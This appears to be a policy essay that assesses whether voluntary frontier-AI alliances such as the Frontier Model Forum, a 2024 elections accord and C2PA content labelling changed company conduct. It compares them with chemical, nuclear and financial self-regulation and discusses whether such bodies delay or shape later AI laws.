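Any of these companies could write a safety framework alone, but sharing information confidentially requires at least one competitor to take part. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with members' experts and lawyers to settle what information members could share and how to protect them legally. Only members can take part in the exchange.

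In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had used the channel to exchange security flaws, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). They had also used it to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" requests, such as a biology question that might come from either a vaccine researcher or someone planning an attack.

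This information sharing is the best evidence that an AI alliance has changed its members' conduct. Without an agreement, the legal risks would make it hard for companies to tell competitors how to break a model. It is much less certain that the sharing made any model safer. The Forum says the information supported members' efforts to improve safety, but its update doesn't give the number of warnings or an example of a flaw that one company fixed because another had reported it.

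The full agreement is not public either, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum enforces it, as a reader's comment on *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out. The Forum could publish the typical time between one member reporting a jailbreak and the others blocking it without revealing any secrets. If that time fell from thirty days to three, for example, outsiders would have good evidence that the channel worked.

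Members may find it easiest to share information when doing so also protects their business. According to the blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used the Forum in April 2026 to exchange methods for detecting Chinese competitors that copy their models. Copies may lack the original's safeguards, so sharing these methods could reduce risk, but the three companies would have wanted to stop the copying anyway.

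The Forum planned to pilot information sharing with other frontier developers. But when Meserole addressed Congress in June 2026, it still had the same six members as two years earlier.

### Grants and technical reports

The Frontier Model Forum's research fund is easier to measure. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the money came from the four founding companies and donors including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund started in late 2023 with just over $10 million. Even if the companies had provided all of it, they would have paid an average of only about $2.5 million each.

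In December 2025 the Forum announced 11 grants, chosen from over 100 proposals and worth more than $5 million, or roughly $450,000 each on average (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (2025)). The grants probably allowed some useful research that would otherwise have had to wait. They change a member's conduct only if the member uses the results, for example by running a new virology test before a release and delaying the model if it scores too high.

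Control of the fund has also moved closer to the industry. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran it at first. The institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. An organisation with AI companies on its board now oversees grants for studying the dangers of their products, though this does not mean that it favours research that suits them.

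The Forum publishes technical reports and issue briefs. In February 2025 it released a brief on thresholds, the points at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need extra safeguards, and in March it released one on reporting the results of biological safety tests. Such work can save each company from solving the same problem separately.

It is hard to find a member that clearly changed its practice as a result. Seventeen months after the brief on thresholds, the Future of Life Institute was still advising OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable, and Anthropic to replace descriptions with numbers. A short public table showing which recommendations each member had adopted would make refusals visible, but the companies that would look bad sit on the Forum's board.

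### The 2024 elections accord

Technology companies made a broader joint promise at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024 to take "reasonable precautions" against the use of AI to disrupt elections (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*). Their accord contained eight commitments, including detecting deceptive content, telling the public about company policies and working with civil society.

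In *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center, a New York policy institute, examined what 27 signatories had reported about their progress. The companies had three chances to report: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update on the accord's website in September, and a request from the Brennan Center in December.

About 85% of the companies gave Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, at least some information. Fewer than half provided an update for the accord's website, and only 12 answered the Brennan Center. Across these three opportunities to report, the companies addressed an average of 66% of the commitments. Six signatories, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, responded all three times.

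Companies evidently took Senator Warner's questions more seriously than a request for a report under their own agreement. Warner could not fine them for breaking a voluntary promise, but he could hold hearings and propose laws. The agreement's organisers had no comparable way to pressure a company that stayed silent.

The 66% figure measures reporting, not the share of promises that companies kept. The Brennan Center's *Appendix* (2025) explains that its researchers took companies' claims as truthful and did not check them against outside evidence. Some answers also gave the researchers little to assess. X, for instance, wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no mechanism for detecting AI-made content.

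Google gave one of the more substantial answers, describing election information panels, media literacy work and a €25 million contribution to fact-checking. It is unclear how many of these activities Google started because of the accord. YouTube had already shown election information panels in 2020.

The same difficulty appears in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update*, in which companies were supposed to describe progress between February and September 2024. Adobe begins its entry by saying that it co-founded two groups that promote labels for digital content, but it did so years before the accord. To measure the accord's effect, a reader would need to exclude such earlier work, and the signatories had not agreed on a baseline for doing so.

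AI-made disinformation did not visibly decide any major election in 2024. The Brennan Center does not credit the accord with this, and doing so would be hard without knowing how many attempts the companies stopped. Commentary in Just Security, published after the period the commitments covered had ended, called them an admirable start but criticised their lack of concrete benchmarks.

### Labels on AI-made content

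Outsiders can check whether companies keep their promises to label AI-made images and videos. In 2021 Microsoft, Adobe, the BBC and three other organisations began developing Content Credentials, a standard for labelling files with information about how they were made. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, oversees the standard.

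Companies need an alliance to mark videos usefully, because if OpenAI used a format that only its own software could read, a person who saw the video on TikTok would learn nothing from the mark. The companies have agreed on a common format, but social media platforms must also preserve the information and show it to users.

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025), a Washington Post reporter made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it contained Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube told users that the video was altered or synthetic, and it put the notice in a description that viewers had to open.

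The Post used only one video, but a larger test had a similar result. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos on five platforms the same month. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools.

These results look very different from the White House scores, where the companies did best on marking AI-made content, with an average of 92%. That average includes companies that made no audio or images and received the points automatically, but the eight that did make them still averaged 84%. Wang and colleagues mainly checked whether developers had marking tools and worked on common standards. OpenAI's video did carry the mark, so the company kept that part of the promise, but the mark was of little use to viewers once the platforms had removed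 it.

When Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026 with more than 200 new images and videos, it found that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit, and Google had become more consistent in adding C2PA information to its own output.

More users now see a label, which is a change in conduct. The alliance supplied the standard that made this possible. But journalists had embarrassed the companies five months earlier, and new labelling rules in California and the European Union were approaching, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from membership.

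In some of the remaining failures, platforms did not recognise other companies' labels, which is the kind of problem C2PA exists to solve. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, Pinterest recognised C2PA information from OpenAI but not from Google. Instagram recognised some images from Meta's own AI, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, because Meta marked them differently. Meta was not adding Content Credentials to images from its AI website, although it helps steer the coalition that promotes them.

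The Partnership on AI, an industry-backed body whose members include Google and Meta, was willing to criticise the companies in public. After the first audit, Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership told Indicator that the results proved a need for "rigorous verification". She asked companies to explain any specific technical obstacles and not use complexity "as a shield for inaction". Her criticism gave outsiders a clearer account of the problem than the companies did. Google did not answer Indicator's questions, and Meta declined to comment on the record.

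## What self-regulation achieved in chemicals, nuclear power and finance

The AI alliances are too young for anyone to have measured whether they prevent accidents, but three older industries have decades of records. In chemicals, members of a safety programme seem to have had fewer serious accidents, but they cut pollution no faster than other companies. Nuclear operators set up a much stricter body and became far more reliable, though the government was also tightening supervision. Stockbrokers answer to a body that can ban them from the business, yet many with records of misconduct keep working.

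### Responsible Care and pollution

Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry adopted after the Bhopal disaster, had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), explain that the codes told companies what to do but not what results to achieve. The pollution code required an "ongoing reduction of wastes" without naming an amount, so a company could comply by redesigning a chemical process or by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress every year. One of the trade association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so.

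King and Lenox tested whether members cut pollution faster than other companies, using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous a spill would be, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

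The companies that joined were dirtier than similar companies that stayed out. This fits the theory of adverse selection, but large companies and well-known ones, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation, also joined more often. King and Lenox found no sign that the membership steadily got worse through clean companies leaving or dirty ones joining in large numbers later.

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but members improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, non-members sped up while members kept about the same pace.

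To allow for selection effects, King and Lenox also ran a test that in effect compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left. The difference between members and non-members was then too small to distinguish from chance, but few companies joined or left during those years, so the test relied on little data. The study gives good reason to doubt that the programme sped up members' progress, but only weak evidence that it slowed it.

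Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, handled selection differently. Using data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, they looked for factors that would make a company more likely to join Responsible Care but would not directly change pollution at the plant being studied. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives Dow Chemical as an example. If local politicians press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join, and joining brings its Louisiana plant into the programme too. Because the pressure in New Jersey does not directly make the Louisiana plant cleaner, any change in Louisiana should come from the programme.

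By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase cancelled out three to four years of progress. The result depends on the assumption that companies did not copy cleaner methods from one plant to another. The earlier version, which covered fewer plants, found that members did not reduce their pollution per employee, and in several tests raised it by 7% to 9%. The lack of a benefit is therefore more certain than the size of the harm.

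### Why accidents fell when pollution did not

The same two economists found a much better result for safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

Member plants had more accidents than others. Slides that accompany the study *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* show 1.59 accidents a year for every 100 member plants and 1.12 for every 100 others. But members tended to be bigger companies in dirtier lines of business, so they might have had more accidents even if they hadn't joined.

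To correct for this, the researchers used the share of a company's toxic emissions that came under special federal air pollution rules. A company with a high share had to cut those emissions whether or not it joined, so joining required little extra work. Equipment that captures fumes does not prevent falls or tank explosions, so the share should not affect accidents directly.

On this estimate, Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 member plants, a fall of 69.3%. That is probably too optimistic, because it implies that without the programme member plants would have had about 4.3 accidents per 100, nearly four times the rate at other plants. The result was also statistically significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard. When the researchers instead matched member plants with similar non-members, they found 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants. This implies a fall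 of about 29%, from 2.25 to the actual rate of 1.59. The smaller estimate is easier to believe, although matching cannot correct for unmeasured differences between plants.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast between accidents and pollution by what a company spent on each improvement and what it gained in return. An explosion destroys the company's own property and exposes it to lawsuits and higher insurance costs. Managers can prevent some accidents by paying closer attention, and workers have an interest in helping. Cutting pollution often means buying new equipment or redesigning production. Several of the chemicals were unregulated, so a company that released less of them might gain nothing.

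Chief executives also had to sign their companies' reports, and executives from leading companies pressed laggards at regional meetings. This pressure may have been enough to make managers fix cheap problems that already threatened profits, but it did not make companies pay for cleaner plants.

### Compulsory certification

Responsible Care's critics had long wanted outsiders to check what members did. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that in 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 member facilities with nine questions about policies they had promised to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question, or about one in ten of all the facilities called. The association introduced peer reviews in 1996. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to provide the information.

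The law also came to require most of what was in the programme. The share that went beyond legal requirements fell from 87% in 1988 to 25% in 2002, according to Quality Digest. That year the association decided to require certification by independent auditors, which companies had to obtain from 2005 and renew every three years.

This gave researchers a natural experiment, because they could compare the change at member plants after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants, which did not need certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no detectable effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no detectable effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Both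 studies covered 1996 to 2010 and tested whether selection could explain the result.

The most likely reason is that the auditors certified management practices rather than results. A company can have an excellent procedure for reviewing its emissions and still emit as much as before. Audits under the White House accord have the same weakness. They would check results if, for example, auditors had to report how often a model helped with a dangerous request.

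Certification may also have come too late to improve safety much. Li and colleagues (2014) found no reduction in accidents from membership between 1995 and 2010. Either the early gains had faded or other companies had caught up. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017, but without figures for non-members, nobody can tell how much of the cut was due to the programme.

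### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Nuclear operators took inspection much more seriously. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The fullest description of how INPO works comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied it in 2010 as a possible model for the oil industry.

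At that time, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, then another week or two on the report. About a third of the team were permanent inspectors. The rest were on loan from other operators, some for up to two years and some for that inspection only, and none could come from the company being inspected. The team watched staff handle simulated emergencies and looked at maintenance, training and how the plant dealt with its own mistakes. INPO discouraged box-ticking and didn't write its reports as checklists.

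INPO then gave each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 operators in a private room and read out every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant serious operating problems and led to a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. At dinner, in front of a larger audience, INPO named only the plants with the top grade.

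Attendance was compulsory, so executives could not send a deputy to avoid embarrassment, according to Claims Journal (2010). Michael Morris, who chaired American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at the company's two nuclear units but was less sure about two of its coal-fired ones.

A bad grade also meant higher insurance premiums, because the operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, could see the grades and charged better plants less. An operator that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and none had ever tried. In the earlier example of five companies, a company gained 5 a year by secretly dropping its safety work. Raising that company's premium by 6 a year would wipe out the gain for as long as the bad grade lasted, without members having to vote to fine one of their own.

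Besides the insurer, INPO could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a plant. INPO told the NRC when it found serious problems at a site. The best-known case is Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where inspectors from December 1984 onwards reported widespread safety problems, including staff asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and arranged more inspections, but the owner's response did not satisfy it. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut. A panel convened by INPO condemned the owner's plan for reopening, and several top executives lost their jobs.

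INPO's criticism was not enough until the regulator, the NRC, acted. *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's standard history of INPO, describes a surprising success for self-regulation. But as King and Lenox note, Rees also called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

### How much safer INPO made the plants

American reactors improved a great deal after 1979. A typical reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible annual output in the 1980s and about 91% by 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor to none at the average plant. Workers' routine exposure to radiation fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

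These figures come from INPO's own testimony, and they cannot show how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Researchers could compare members with non-members in the chemical industry, but every nuclear operator belonged to INPO. The NRC was also demanding changes. *Learning by Accident?*, by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, found that the risk of unplanned outages fell substantially after NRC-led safety efforts. INPO and the NRC probably each made the other more effective, which would make their separate contributions even harder to measure.

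Neither the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) nor INPO, the industry's own safety body, prevented a dangerous failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 the operator discovered that leaks had badly corroded the lid of the reactor vessel, a vital barrier against the release of radiation. GAO, Congress's audit agency, called it the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. The NRC had let the operator delay the shutdown needed for an inspection. In a report, INPO blamed the company for putting production ahead of safety and warned that other operators might have the same problem, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002). The public learned of the warning only because someone leaked the report to the New York Times.

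The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) appears to inspect strictly despite having little formal independence. The industry pays for it, utility executives make up its board, and it keeps its findings secret. The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised it for a conflict of interest. Yet *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". An industry board may tolerate harsh inspectors if every member fears the next accident and an insurer and a regulator will act on what the inspectors find. Without pressure from the insurer and the regulator, the board and its secrecy could protect a careless member.

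INPO has more formal safeguards when it accredits operators' training programmes, which federal rules require. The NRC checks the accreditation process every year. According to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), five people decide each case, and three of them must come from outside the nuclear utilities. SAFA could use a similar panel to accredit auditors.

### Stockbrokers with a record

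FINRA has stronger formal powers than INPO. It can fine stockbrokers, suspend them or bar them from the industry, and it disciplines hundreds of people a year.

In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru examined what happens to brokers and other financial advisers after misconduct. They used FINRA's public employment and disciplinary records for everyone registered between 2005 and 2015. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. Someone with a record was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

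About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, and 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. So roughly 72% of advisers with new misconduct were still working in the industry a year later. The firms that hired those who had lost their jobs tended to already employ more people with misconduct records.

FINRA should not necessarily have barred all 72. The study's definition of misconduct included customer complaints that firms had settled, and some of those would not justify ending a career. The study also can't show how much misconduct FINRA prevents, because there is no similar group of brokers outside its reach. But if past offenders are five times as likely to offend, a stricter regulator could have protected some customers by keeping more offenders out. Since 2022 FINRA has been able to make firms with unusually many past offenders set money aside, which gives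 those firms a reason to hire more carefully.

FINRA does at least publish the records, so outsiders could discover the problem and measure it. Nobody could do the same with INPO's grades.

Finance also had a form of supervision that companies could decline. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission began a voluntary programme that left large investment banks to assess their own risks. Banks such as Bear Stearns badly underestimated what a fall in house prices would do to them. The agency's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", according to the oil spill commission.

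### Which conditions frontier AI has

King later wrote for the Tuck School of Business that effective programmes rely on campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that they need clear, impartial checks on compliance.

| Condition | Responsible Care | INPO | FINRA | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator behind the body | Agencies enforced the law, not the codes | The NRC can close a plant | The SEC oversees it, and membership is compulsory | None behind SAFA as planned |
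| An insurer that rewards good conduct | Not part of the programme | Premiums depend on grades | Not part of the system | No known equivalent |
| Visible failures | Serious accidents and reported emissions | Shutdowns and other events that operators report | Customer complaints, though fraud can stay hidden | Some public incidents; others depend on disclosure |
| Few and similar members | 130 to 160 varied companies in the 1990s | 26 operators in 2010, with similar plants | Thousands of varied firms | Few leading companies, with different business models |

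Frontier AI most resembles nuclear power in having few leading companies. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic could meet in one room and hear each other's grades, as nuclear executives do. But the companies would have less in common if the group included Meta and developers of open models, and Chinese developers would probably not join.

INPO now has a similar problem with newcomers. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to rules INPO had developed for much larger reactors. New AI developers and designs appear all the time, so a body that suits its founders could soon leave out an important developer.

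AI accidents are only partly visible, but a safety body can act before one becomes public. INPO collects reports of equipment failures and human errors from every plant and warns the other plants without naming the one where the problem occurred. SAFA's planned incident-reporting rules could do something similar if they covered near misses as well as harm.

The lack of a regulator is a more serious gap. AI companies have had reason to fear Washington since the overnight freeze of June 2026. But the NRC's power helped INPO because operators could predict what would trigger it, and because INPO could pass on evidence. An order issued without established rules gives companies less reason to follow SAFA's standards, since following them might not protect the companies. California's law and those coming into force in New York and Illinois are more predictable, though none requires companies to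 obey SAFA.

A government could supply some of the missing pressure without creating a new agency. The oil spill commission pointed out that offshore drillers need federal leases, which the government could grant only to companies that join a safety institute. Officials could put the same condition on contracts to buy AI. Insurers could also ask to see audit results before covering a laboratory, but they would have very little loss history on which to base premiums.

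Competition is harder to change. When INPO began, most nuclear operators were regional utilities that did not compete for customers, so they could lend engineers to a struggling neighbour without losing business. AI companies race to release the most capable model, and one that shares its methods may help a rival catch up. The oil spill commission expected similar worries about trade secrets to make it difficult to set up an equivalent of INPO for the oil industry.

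The contrast with nuclear power has weakened. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2011) notes that utilities had sold about half of American reactors to independent power producers over the previous fifteen years. All the operators still belonged to INPO in 2026, so more competition did not break it up. But those companies also lose money when a plant is badly run. Even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, according to INPO's Jeff Place. Good safety work therefore often pays for itself at a reactor, as preventing accidents did at chemical plants.

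Some AI safety work is profitable in the same way. Customers want an agent that stays within its instructions, so companies have a commercial reason to fix one that doesn't. They gain much less from spending months checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because most of the harm would fall on other people. If AI follows the same pattern as the chemical industry, a voluntary body will make more progress on making agents reliable than on preventing help with biological weapons.

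## Whether voluntary bodies delay or weaken law

Companies have little commercial reason to spend months checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so a law could make the most difference there. Critics say voluntary bodies make such a law less likely, because legislators who see companies acting feel less pressure to act themselves. Defenders reply that companies try out standards that legislators later adopt. The same body could delay a law for two years and then supply most of its text.

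A hypothetical example shows how the two effects trade off. Without a voluntary body, a law would pass in two years and then prevent 50 units of harm a year. The body would prevent 10 units a year until the law passed. If it delayed the law by more than six months without improving it, the body would do more harm than good. A one-year delay would cut the harm prevented over ten years from 400 units to 380. But if the companies' experience improved the law so that it prevented 53 units a year, the total would be 401. After a three-year delay, the law would have to prevent 70 units a year to make up the loss.

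### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

The most direct evidence on delay concerns environmental rules. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether companies can prevent strict rules by adopting mild ones themselves. It used experiments with voters, activists and government officials, three groups that press for environmental regulation. The conservation group Audubon helped the researchers reach the activists, and the study of officials was a pilot for a survey panel called CivicPulse.

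Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The results for activists and officials are more worrying, since activists campaign for laws and officials help to write them. Malhotra wrote in an article for Stanford GSB (2019) that a company that acts first signals that it is solving the problem and that costly regulation is unnecessary. He suggested that stock exchanges' circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall sharply, might save the industry from a new tax.

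The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. This is a difficulty for AI, because a safety standard is most useful when every company joins, which is also when a mild scheme is most likely to reduce demand for a law. The White House accord, with six large signatories, comes closer to full membership than SAFA would without Meta.

The experiments measured reactions to companies' environmental programmes, and people may react differently to AI. Demand for AI law has persisted since the pledges, with large majorities of Americans still wanting compulsory review in 2026, three years after the first White House commitments. Nobody knows how much higher demand would have been without the pledges. In other experiments, news that companies had changed their practices sometimes had the opposite effect, increasing support for a law requiring the change, perhaps because it alerted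 people to the problem. The effect depended on people's political outlook.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) uses a mathematical model to work out when companies gain from regulating themselves. If no regulator is active, companies do so to prevent or end a boycott, which benefits activists at the companies' expense. When a regulator is active, companies gain and activists lose, because companies can use self-regulation to keep the regulator from stepping in. Self-regulation saves administrative costs in the model but causes delay. If AI companies behave the same way, they have more to gain from voluntary schemes in places such as California and Brussels, where officials are ready to regulate, than in Washington.

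### What the events of 2026 suggest

SAFA's founders first asked for federal oversight, and planned a body without it after the draft executive order stalled. Business Today reported that Sam Altman told OpenAI employees the companies would have to create the body without relying on the US government to lead. If the founders had wanted a voluntary body mainly to avoid federal law, they would probably have proposed one as soon as a law looked likely. Zuckerberg and Huang, who had opposed the order, were not involved in founding SAFA.

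This order of events counts against the charge that the founders planned SAFA to block regulation. SAFA could still have that effect, since an official who dislikes regulation can point to a voluntary body whatever its founders wanted. The White House told the companies to agree on standards before the government went further, which made their agreement a reason to wait. After the September accord, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that the United States would stick to self-regulation for major developers. The deadlines officials set in December did not change the accord's legal status. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which still called it "nonbinding".

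But a voluntary scheme can delay a law only if one was coming. Trump had dismissed AI safety concerns as a "hoax" earlier in September, and 李 notes that Congress was moving slowly ahead of the midterm elections. So the accord may not have replaced any federal law. Better evidence will come when Congress votes on a bill with penalties. The critics' claim will look much stronger if companies or legislators cite the accord or SAFA as a reason to reject the bill.

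### From company policy to legal duty

The best evidence for defenders of voluntary bodies is the history of safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first well-known one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. At Seoul in 2024, companies promised that each would publish one. By the end of 2025, California and the European Union had both created legal duties based on the same idea.

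California's approach came from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which based its principles on "trust but verify". Companies would manage the risks and disclose how, and the government would check their claims. The state then passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) called it a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. Every frontier developer must publish transparency reports. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework each year, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy.

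The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models and adds further duties for the most powerful models. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a company can meet those duties, including by writing a safety framework. Companies may decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but they must still obey the Act.

| Scheme | Who writes a company's framework | Who checks it |
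|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | The company | Nobody with legal powers |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | The company, following the code | The European Commission's AI Office |
| SB 53, in force from 2026 | The company | State officials, but with no routine inspection |
| Illinois law, audits from 2028 | The company | An independent auditor every year |

The pledges did not stop these laws, and they gave legislators something to copy. They may also have influenced how strict the laws were. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it. The law he signed a year later relied mainly on disclosure. California might have passed a stricter law, or none, if the companies had not already had their own frameworks.

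SB 53 makes a company legally accountable for its own commitments but provides no systematic way to verify that it keeps them, according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). ARI, a campaign group, expected enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found that it aligned with them only partially or vaguely.

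A law of this kind also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that could be fined for breaking its framework is safer if the framework is vague than if it sets numerical limits. This legal risk may have contributed to the companies' retreat from their promises to pause, though competition explains it at least as well.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, examines California's disclosure law a year after it passed. It argues that rules written too early may entrench bad policy, while rules written too late may leave people exposed to serious harm. It defends the law as a way out of this dilemma because disclosure at least produces evidence for the next law. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks.

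California still has to decide which companies SB 53 should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and which incident reports deserve attention first. These choices will determine how much the law achieves. Ziosi and colleagues also want a stronger supply of evaluators and better reporting of serious incidents to the government. They think the state must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could sharply speed up progress. Two contributors to the report have since moved to AI companies, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to Anthropic and Dean Ball to OpenAI. Their moves don't discredit its analysis, but they show that companies and policymakers draw on the same small pool of experts.

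SAFA could help with the shortage of evaluators. Illinois will need auditors by 2028, and if SAFA has accredited some by then, officials may find it easiest to use its list. The founders' standards for auditors would then affect how well a public law works. Definitions could matter just as much. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American state bills, European law and voluntary frameworks, and finds broad agreement on what to regulate but disagreement over definitions and scope. Such details have often held up legislation, so a body that offered a ready-made definition of a frontier model could speed up a law and decide whom it covers.

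### What companies say and how they lobby

Leading AI companies often say they want regulation. On 23 September 2026, a day after 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, Altman asked the UN Security Council for national and international standards, as Stan reported. OpenAI also asked Washington to lead work on standards for AI systems that improve themselves. Supporting regulation in general commits a company to little, so its position on particular bills is more informative.

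For example, a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 listed the bill's supporters and opponents. Anthropic was the only frontier developer named among the supporters, alongside labour, civil society and AI safety groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, opposed it unless legislators amended it. According to the analysis, some groups might not have updated their positions after late amendments.

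A company can thus stay quiet about a bill while funding a trade group that fights it. The Frontier Model Forum's policy of not lobbying does little to reassure critics, because its members can lobby through other organisations. However, a trade group's position is only weak evidence of what any one member wants, because members disagree. A simple remedy would be for SAFA to require each member to publish its own position, and those of its trade groups, on every major AI safety bill.

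Support for a federal law can also hide a wish for weaker rules. In March 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a national business lobby, praised the White House's plan for a single framework that would prevent a "50-state patchwork". Companies reasonably object to following many different sets of rules. But if Congress copied SB 53 and barred states from going further, Illinois could lose its audits. A company could campaign for that law and truthfully say it supported regulation.

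Lehane's endorsement of four California bills is therefore better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than the company's call for federal standards. Anthropic's support for SB 53 was also a real commitment, although the law required little beyond what Anthropic already did. Neither company's record supports the view that all AI companies quietly oppose regulation, but neither has yet had to accept a law that could stop it from releasing a product.

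### The lawsuit over a slowdown

Competition law can make it harder for companies to act together, even when they want to. On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers across the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

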